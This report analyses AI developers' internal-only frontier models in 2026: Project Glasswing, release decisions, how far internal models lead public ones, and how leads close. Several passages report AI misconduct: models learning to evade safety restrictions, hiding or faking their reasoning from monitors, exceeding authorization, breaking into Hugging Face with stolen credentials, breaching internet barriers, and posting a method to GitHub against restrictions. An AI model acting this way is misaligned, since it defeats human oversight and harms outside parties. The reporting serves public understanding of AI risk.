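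Safeguards could in theory let the public use such a model without helping attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) acknowledged that the company had not yet developed strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. They are hard to build partly because an attacker and a professional security tester may make the same request, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers would also make the model useless for defence. The developer therefore gives the model first to people who maintain important software, and releases it more widely once the safeguards improve.

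Holding the model back helps only for a limited time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards. The plan could fail sooner if someone stole the model or a trusted user misused it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced, on April 7, 2026, that it would not release the model generally. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the people who could fix them) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason for its decision. It added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, did not require it to withhold the model, so the policy would also have allowed a general release.

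Anthropic set up a programme called Project Glasswing to give defenders access. *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The listed price was $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model wrote.

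In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated May 22, reported the first results. Partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

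### More flaws than people could fix

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Volunteers maintain many of these, and they could not keep up.

| Flaws in open-source software, by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model itself rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that proved genuine | 1,587 |
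| Checked flaws that reviewers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overrated the severity. Of the 530 reports, 175 use the model's own severity rating, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send flaws without checking them first.

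Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance reported that 97 of 1,596 had been patched, or about 6%. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since most of the reports were recent, and thought it had missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But it also said the maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

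These percentages leave out the flaws that partners fixed in their own products, where progress was probably faster. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because they could repair their own code directly.

The figures support the claim that defenders need time, but they also make a head start of a few months look short. The programme also creates a risk by giving insiders information that attackers would want. On May 22 Anthropic knew of another 827 confirmed flaws, rated high or critical, that it had not yet reported. Until it reported them, some of its staff and the security firms helping it knew about weaknesses in widely used software that the maintainers might not know about.

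Anthropic later began selling a model of this class without offering everything it could do. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Since September 1, anyone has been able to use Fable 5.1, which declines high-risk cybersecurity requests or passes them to other Claude models. Only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits.

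### OpenAI's two decisions

OpenAI made a similar split that month, when it put GPT-6 Astra on sale without its most advanced cyber functions. The public loses less under this approach than it did under Glasswing. Outsiders can use Astra for science, law or business soon after staff can, and insiders keep exclusive access mainly in the field that OpenAI considers dangerous.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests, as Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it did so because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

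Anthropic's reason was different. It feared what attackers would do with Mythos Preview, so it could reduce the danger by choosing its users carefully. A model that exceeds its instructions can also cause trouble for an honest user, and vetting customers does little to prevent that.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. If the newer model is at least as capable, the decision delayed public access by only weeks, which fits Shlegeris's view that competition limits how long a company can hold a model back. The decision also shows that a company can cancel a planned launch for safety reasons and remain in business.

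### Whether the best models should stay inside

The debate over internal-only models, which Mills reported in Axios on November 24, concerned a more lasting restriction. Under one version, companies would keep the underlying models to themselves and sell products built on them for particular purposes, such as office work, science or mathematics. Outsiders would get some of the benefits without being able to direct the full model.

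Mills's sources were worried about control as well as misuse. They said that reinforcement learning was teaching models to get around safety restrictions when doing so earned a higher score. They also said that some of the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, developers can't rely on a model's chain of thought to find out what it is doing. Some researchers thought these problems were solvable. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, which would leave insiders with no new models to keep to themselves.

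All of this rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources. That is a lot for one article, so it is reasonable to believe that the debate took place, but readers can't judge how many of the sources had used the models, how senior they were or how widely their colleagues agreed. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) notes that neither company had formally decided to stop releasing new models. On the record, OpenAI said only that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

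Anthropic went further six days later, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay describes a world in which many developers can build powerful AI and the risk depends partly on whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The Associated Press account, carried in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model and mentions no pause in releases, so it is unclear how much Anthropic was withholding.

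### Risks that stay in the building

An Anthropic spokesperson gave Mills an objection to the internal-only idea: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but an employee could still misuse it, or the model could cause damage during the company's own work.

Two incidents in 2026 show that keeping a model from customers does not protect people from what it does in training and testing. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Mills says the models responsible were unreleased. In September, an internal research model at OpenAI got past the barriers separating it from the internet. unwire.hk reports that OpenAI responded by pausing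 training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

A developer that thinks a model is too hard to control therefore has reason to limit its own use as well. Anthropic said in November that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News. This delays insiders' use of a private model in research, where it may be most valuable to them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to impose on all frontier developers when a model is much more capable. A company that waited that long alone would risk falling behind, since by Amodei's account American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

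Supporters of restricted access can reply that it still removes one large source of danger. Millions of customers include far more would-be criminals than a company's staff, and a developer can watch its own staff more closely. This is a good argument for keeping a hacking tool off general sale, but a weaker one for holding back a model that might escape its developer's control, because that risk depends less on the number of customers.

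### Favoured partners

Staged access also creates a second group of privileged users. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early use of Mythos Preview could help them against smaller competitors that didn't have it. Besides helping partners repair code, the model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, according to Anthropic. Banks outside the programme didn't have that help.

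Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were among the chosen organisations, also offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic had security reasons to include them, since much of the world depends on software they run and a programme without them would have protected far fewer people. But it also had commercial reasons to please them, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the selection.

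Restricting Mythos Preview to cybersecurity work reduces the unfairness, since the terms did not allow JPMorganChase to use it to choose investments. Widening access also reduces the unfairness, but the programme had only about 200 organisations after its June expansion, and Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

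### Withholding a model and withholding information

Most people could not test Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, as they could have if the model were on sale. They had to rely on Anthropic and those it had given access. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that the model finds flaws better than other models. He also finds something "fishy" in the programme's data and objects that Anthropic is asking for trust while refusing to release details.

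If Schneier is right about the comparison, attackers could already do as well with public models, so the case for withholding Mythos Preview is much weaker and insiders have less of an advantage. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's view. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The model also scored highest on two academic tests of writing exploits, although Anthropic had supported the development of both. Researchers without access still couldn't run the comparison themselves.

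Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details. By convention, researchers who find a security flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. Publishing earlier would show attackers what to target. This justifies withholding details of particular flaws for a limited period, but not hiding that a model exists, how it performs in tests or how staff are using it.

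A company can withhold a model and still publish a lot about it. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. The card could not give outsiders the model's abilities, but in it Anthropic warned them to prepare for attacks by similar models.

Product launches usually prompt this kind of disclosure. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, came out on the day of the launch and includes a section on the company's internal use of the model. A model that stays in-house has no launch to prompt a report, so its developer can choose whether to publish one unless the law requires it.

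## How far ahead internal models have been, and for how long

Developers choose what to reveal about their internal models, so outsiders have no complete record of how long staff use each one before anyone else can. But enough dates are public to estimate the lag for about a dozen models. The estimates range from eleven days to ten months, partly because the dates mark very different events.

### When a lag starts

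OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to Shlegeris. Post-training came after that, so staff had the finished assistant for only part of those seven months.

His ten-month figure for o1 starts even earlier in development. It runs from November 2023, when a research project called Q* already existed, to September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. The project may not have had a model as good as o1 at first, so ten months probably overstates how long staff had one.

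The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a remark by Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had by then released two versions under that name, one about seven months before he wrote and the other about three, and he did not say which he meant. The lag between training and release was two to five months if he meant the older version, or six to nine if he meant the newer one. He also did not say whether he was counting from the end of pretraining or the end of all training.

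The start date for Mythos Preview, February 24, 2026, is more useful because that is when ordinary staff could begin working with the model.

If a developer doesn't say when it first had a model, the dates of outside testing can provide a minimum for how long the model existed before launch. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists such dates, which Claude Opus 4.6 compiled and miclchen spot-checked. Outside testers had early versions of GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before launch. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the earliest dates listed are 11 and 12 days before launch.

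### When a lag ends

A model's released version may be weaker than an internal version with the same name. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that the released version of OpenAI's o3 did worse on a reasoning test than a preview version.

The same article describes an experimental OpenAI model that scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model was a research system and not a product, so there is no obvious release date for measuring the lag between internal and public access. Some of the work behind it may have reached the public through ChatGPT Agent, which an OpenAI researcher said was trained with the help of the same reinforcement-learning system.

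The end date for Mythos Preview is June 2026, when Anthropic released a model of the same class, three to four months after staff began using the preview widely. OpenAI announced the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9 in *GPT‑5.6* (2026). It described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. So even without Anthropic's June release, the public would have had a model comparable in this one respect after about four and a half months. But the comparison is OpenAI's own, and Sol's safeguards may have kept many customers from using these skills.

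In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. If GPT-6 Astra was at least as good, the lag lasted more than three months. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company allowed insiders only limited use, paused it when the model got around security restrictions, and restored limited access several weeks before July 20.

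The newest models are even harder to date. N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* reports that OpenAI had been training another internal model since August 28. On September 8, OpenAI announced that this model had solved a famous problem about fluids. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI still had not named the model when it published hundreds of the model's other results in October. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, may or may not be the public version. At Anthropic, a staff mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives a timeline of that project that starts on October 6.

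OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for at least about five weeks before releasing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, demonstrated the model to politicians and regulators in late July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*.

| Model | First known internally | What that date marks | First public results | General availability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
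| GPT-4 | August 2022 | End of pretraining | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Shlegeris |
| o1 | November 2023 | Existence of the research project | September 2024 | September 2024 (preview) | About 10 months | Shlegeris |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January–April 2024 | Training | June 2024 | June and October 2024 (two versions) | 2–9 months | Amodei |
| GPT-4o | March 2024 | Outside testers' access | May 2024 | May 2024 | At least 2.5 months | miclchen |
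| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025 | First disclosure | July 2025 | Unclear | Unknown | The Decoder |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | METR's access | August 2025 | August 7, 2025 | At least 4 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025 | Start of UK AISI's tests | November 2025 | November 24, 2025 | At least 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026 | Apollo Research's access | February 2026 | February 5, 2026 | At least 12 days | miclchen |
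| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Widespread staff use | April 7, 2026 | June 2026 (similar model) | 3–4 months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Erdős model | May 2026 | First disclosure | May 2026 | September 2026, if Astra is as good | More than 3 months | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late July 2026 | Demonstration in Washington | August 1, 2026 | From September 3, 2026 | At least 5 weeks | The Decoder |
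| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | August 28, 2026 | Training under way | September 8, 2026 | November 17, 2026, if GPT-6.2 Astra is as good | About 12 weeks or more | N+ |
| Claude used for the Riemann proof | October 6, 2026 | First entry in the project's timeline | November 20, 2026 | None by November 24, 2026 | At least 7 weeks | Freedom Bunker |

### Mathematical results as signs of a gap

Mathematics provided much of the public evidence about internal models in 2026. Proofs are useful evidence because outsiders can check them without access to the model that produced them.

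On August 1 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. The Decoder reports that the tokens would have cost customers about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems and failed. It had not solved any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

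Five weeks later, OpenAI claimed one of them with a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* says the model responsible was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which had begun reaching customers only five days before the claim. By November, the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

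Better models were only part of the reason for the change. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and they produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026). At the $40 per million output tokens that OpenAI later charged for GPT-6.2 Astra, that would cost about $5.2 million. In August, Brown had said that the company did not spend much on each problem. OpenAI also concentrated on Navier–Stokes after hearing that other mathematicians were working on something similar, which suggested that a solution was within reach. With the same budget and hint, Astra might have done better than it had in August.

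OpenAI's next release was better evidence about the model itself. On October 6 the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the manuscripts came from the model that had worked on Navier–Stokes. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's paid services. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Many customers could afford that much computing but couldn't use the model.

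The results varied in reliability. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The count of 372 families is not a success rate, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant and one family can contain several results.

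Measuring how much better the model was would require giving the best public model the same problems and the same computing power. Public models were also producing new mathematics. Meta said its Muse Spark had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. That is far fewer than several hundred, but we don't know how many problems those mathematicians tried.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most thoroughly checked of these results. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in Lean that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the theorem written in a file, but someone also has to check that the theorem correctly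 states the hypothesis.

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, certified the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 21. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools matched the theorem to the library's statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the roughly 17-million-line proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, not the broader version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. No human fully understands the argument yet, and the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize.

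We can't tell from the proof how much of the achievement depended on private access. Alpöge is a number theorist who had been planning for this problem since he was a student, and he steered the work towards a promising approach. Claude then supplied steps that he had not mastered, and he wrote that near the end it "far outpaced" him. It would be fairer to compare him with a mathematician of similar ability using the best public model for the same six weeks than with the average customer.

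A week after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, Mills reported her sources' claim that OpenAI and Anthropic had "far more powerful" unreleased models, so the launch had probably not closed the gap. The claim can't be converted into months or test scores, and it is relative to each company's own products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra 62 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI's staff would therefore need a model that scores higher than Fable 5.2 to be ahead of the public on that index.

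### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

On November 22 OpenAI published an essay by Pachocki that charts the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This measure of progress does not rely on individual achievements. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text or code that was not in its training data, so lower is better.

The model reads one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For N tokens, the score is

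log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. A score of L means that the model gave the correct token a probability of e^(−L) on a typical step, in the sense of a geometric mean. The percentages below are arithmetic and assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

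| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model whose mathematics took off | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

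Small differences in the score can accompany large differences in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to the model that scored 0.76. According to Pachocki, nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The score then improves greatly by GPT-6.2, and the next internal model scores better still. OpenAI published the chart five days after releasing GPT-6.2, so by then it already had a stronger pretrained model in-house, though that model may not yet have been a usable assistant.

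The flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also shows the measure's biggest weakness. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, mostly through post-training that taught them to reason step by step before answering, but this reasoning does not lower the underlying model's log-perplexity. The chart therefore shows no sign of o1, whose lead was one of the longest on record.

The scores also can't show which company is ahead. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, while other developers test on different data and train on different mixtures of text. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes how hard each token is to predict. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no equivalent figures are available from other companies. Microsoft's AI chief says such figures would not be directly comparable anyway,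 according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Comparisons between OpenAI's own models are also open to doubt. The company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the chart might not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Close to that limit, a small improvement in the score could mean a large improvement in ability, so we can't judge the internal model's lead from its distance on the chart.

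### From months to ability

METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, GPT-4's seven-month lag means that insiders could have delegated tasks roughly twice as long as outsiders could.

Mythos Preview's lag was about half as long, at roughly three and a half months. If the doubling time had fallen to four months by 2026, this corresponds to

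2^(3.5/4) ≈ 1.8

which is almost the same distance. GPT-4 and Mythos Preview were unusually large steps, so the real distances were probably greater for at least part of the time.

The more recent gap looks small on the Artificial Analysis index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 57 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62. If GPT-6.2 Astra is about as good as the model OpenAI was using for mathematics in September, OpenAI's staff were then five points ahead of its customers. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra gains the same five points when a user raises its effort setting from medium to maximum.

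Five points seems too small a difference to explain hundreds of new results. GPT-6.2 Astra may be weaker than the September model. Or an index that averages many skills may barely reflect a large lead in one of them. Insiders could then be level with the public at most work but far ahead at something important.

### Whether the lags are getting shorter

The lags in the table start at different points in development. GPT-4's starts at the end of pretraining, o1's with an early research project, and Mythos Preview's when staff began using it widely. Mythos Preview's lag would be longer if it started at the end of pretraining. The longest complete lags, for GPT-4 and o1, are also among the oldest, but the different starting points make this weaker support for Shlegeris's view that competition has made companies release sooner.

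The dates for outside testing are more alike, and they get closer to launch over time, from two and a half months before launch for GPT-4o to less than two weeks for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. However, a company can shorten outside testing without shortening its own use of a model, and these dates come from two developers with different practices.

Ordinary new models probably reach the public faster than they did in 2023, given the pressure from competitors, but the record is too inconsistent to establish this. It does not support the same conclusion about the most advanced models. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Erdős model both appear to have been ahead of publicly available models for at least three months in 2026.

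Companies have become much quicker to reveal that some internal models exist. The public saw results from GPT-4 and o1 only when OpenAI released the models. More recently, Anthropic published results for Mythos Preview six weeks after giving staff access, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof eleven days after the date it gave for the model's training. Outsiders therefore sometimes learn about a private model long before they can use it.

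### The models nobody hears about

Companies have more reason to disclose an internal model when it does something impressive, such as producing a famous proof, because the publicity attracts researchers, customers and investors. They gain little from publicizing a model that is only slightly better than the public one. This selective disclosure makes the typical gap between internal and public models look larger than it is. OpenAI's failed attempts at other problems also got much less attention than the ten it solved, although Brown did mention them.

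Other omissions make the gap look smaller than it is. A model that a company never mentions cannot appear in the table, however long staff use it. Several of the start dates are when outsiders first heard of a model, so those models are older than the table shows. An average of the completed lags would also leave out models that are still private, which are the most likely to have long lags.

Companies do not always control when outsiders learn what a private model has discovered. During a test, OpenAI's long-running model found a better way to train a small language model and got around its restrictions to post the method on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people, who did not have the model, had already seen the method and used it to set new records on a public benchmark.

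Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians has urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used. In October OpenAI estimated the computing power and the number of problems it had tried, but did not disclose the prompts or the model's name. Without the name, outsiders can't tell when the public got the same model.

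To measure the lag properly, researchers would need the same four dates for every model, including abandoned ones: the end of pretraining, first use by staff, widespread internal use and general release. To measure the capability gap, they would need to test each company's best internal model and the best public model on the same day, with the same computing power. The tests should follow a fixed schedule, because a company that chooses the day can wait for a flattering result or test just after a launch, when the gap is smallest.

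Some of this information may already exist. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic includes perplexity scores for the company's models, but says he has no private information. If METR repeated its early 2026 exercise with the four companies every few months and published the scores beside those of the best public model, outsiders could see whether the gap was growing without learning how any company built its models.

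## Whether a private lead closes or grows

A company loses its lead when others steal its work, hire its staff, copy its models or make the same discoveries. It can extend the lead if its private models speed up its own research enough to outweigh what others gain in these ways.

### Theft and leaks

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022 and uploaded thousands of pages to a personal account over about a year. During that time he was also working with two Chinese technology companies, including one he had founded. Google found out only at the end of 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

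Ding took designs for the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not a finished model. A rival with these files would still have had to build the data centres and train a model. The case does not show that any company caught up with Google as a result.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would close a gap much faster, because the thief would need only enough chips to run it. Anthropic has treated theft as a serious risk. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article sceptical of the company, reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model while it improved protection against theft. During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

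Accidental leaks usually give away less. In March 2026 *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Mythos in a publicly accessible data store. Outsiders learned about the model before Anthropic announced it, so insiders lost some of their foreknowledge, but nobody could use the draft to build a similar model.

### Staff who change employers

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, claiming that the company was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts or used anything stolen.

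Copying files leaves evidence that a company can take to court. But an engineer who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without copying anything, and California, where most of these companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Lawsuits therefore probably cover only a small part of what companies learn by hiring each other's staff. This hiring mostly helps other frontier companies, which can afford it, and does little for the public.

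### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can distill a model without help from anyone inside the company that built it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling its models.

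These are the accusers' own figures, and both companies would benefit from tougher rules against Chinese competitors. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved the other models.

The MiniMax example shows how quickly copying can begin after a release. It also shows the method's main limit, which is that a rival can't collect answers from a model it can't use and has to learn from weaker public ones.

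### The same discovery elsewhere

DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the best closed models, which is exactly the time between the two releases. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Both claims could be true, and either way, o1's launch had already shown everyone that the approach worked.

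Rivals knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. This is a clearer example because no product revealed the laws, although rumours or departing employees may have helped.

Mythos Preview offers some evidence that rivals can narrow a lead even when they have little access to the model. Amodei wrote in October that by holding the model back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reports. Few outsiders could use the model in that period, so if he is right, competitors must have caught up mostly through their own work. But this is his estimate, made while defending the delay, and he may have meant the lead Anthropic could have had in the market.

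### How long open-weight developers take to catch up

Researchers measure catching up mostly by comparing open-weight models with the best closed models on sale. A developer that releases an open-weight model has reproduced a certain level of ability, by whatever methods, and made it available to everyone.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model then available was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

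Epoch AI's test for being "not significantly better" is lenient. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results to see how much the scores might vary by chance, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. Using the lenient test, Epoch had earlier found that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

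| Measurement | Period or date | Lag behind released closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, ECI | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch, ECI | January – May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| UK AISI, leading Chinese models | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI, leading Chinese models | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
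| Mozilla, time horizons | To September 1, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch, cyber skills | 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, best open model | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model | December 3, 2026 | 177 days |

The figures for public and private benchmarks come from a comparison of 17 tests. For a given score, such as 50% or 55%, the lag is the number of months between the first closed model to pass it and the first open model to do so. Developers can train on public test questions or similar ones, which makes their models look better than they are. Private tests make this harder, and the lag on them was almost twice as long. However, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

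Lags also differ by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, in the cyber version of Epoch's index, the best open model matched the score closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier. The general four-month figure may therefore understate how long a lead in hacking lasts.

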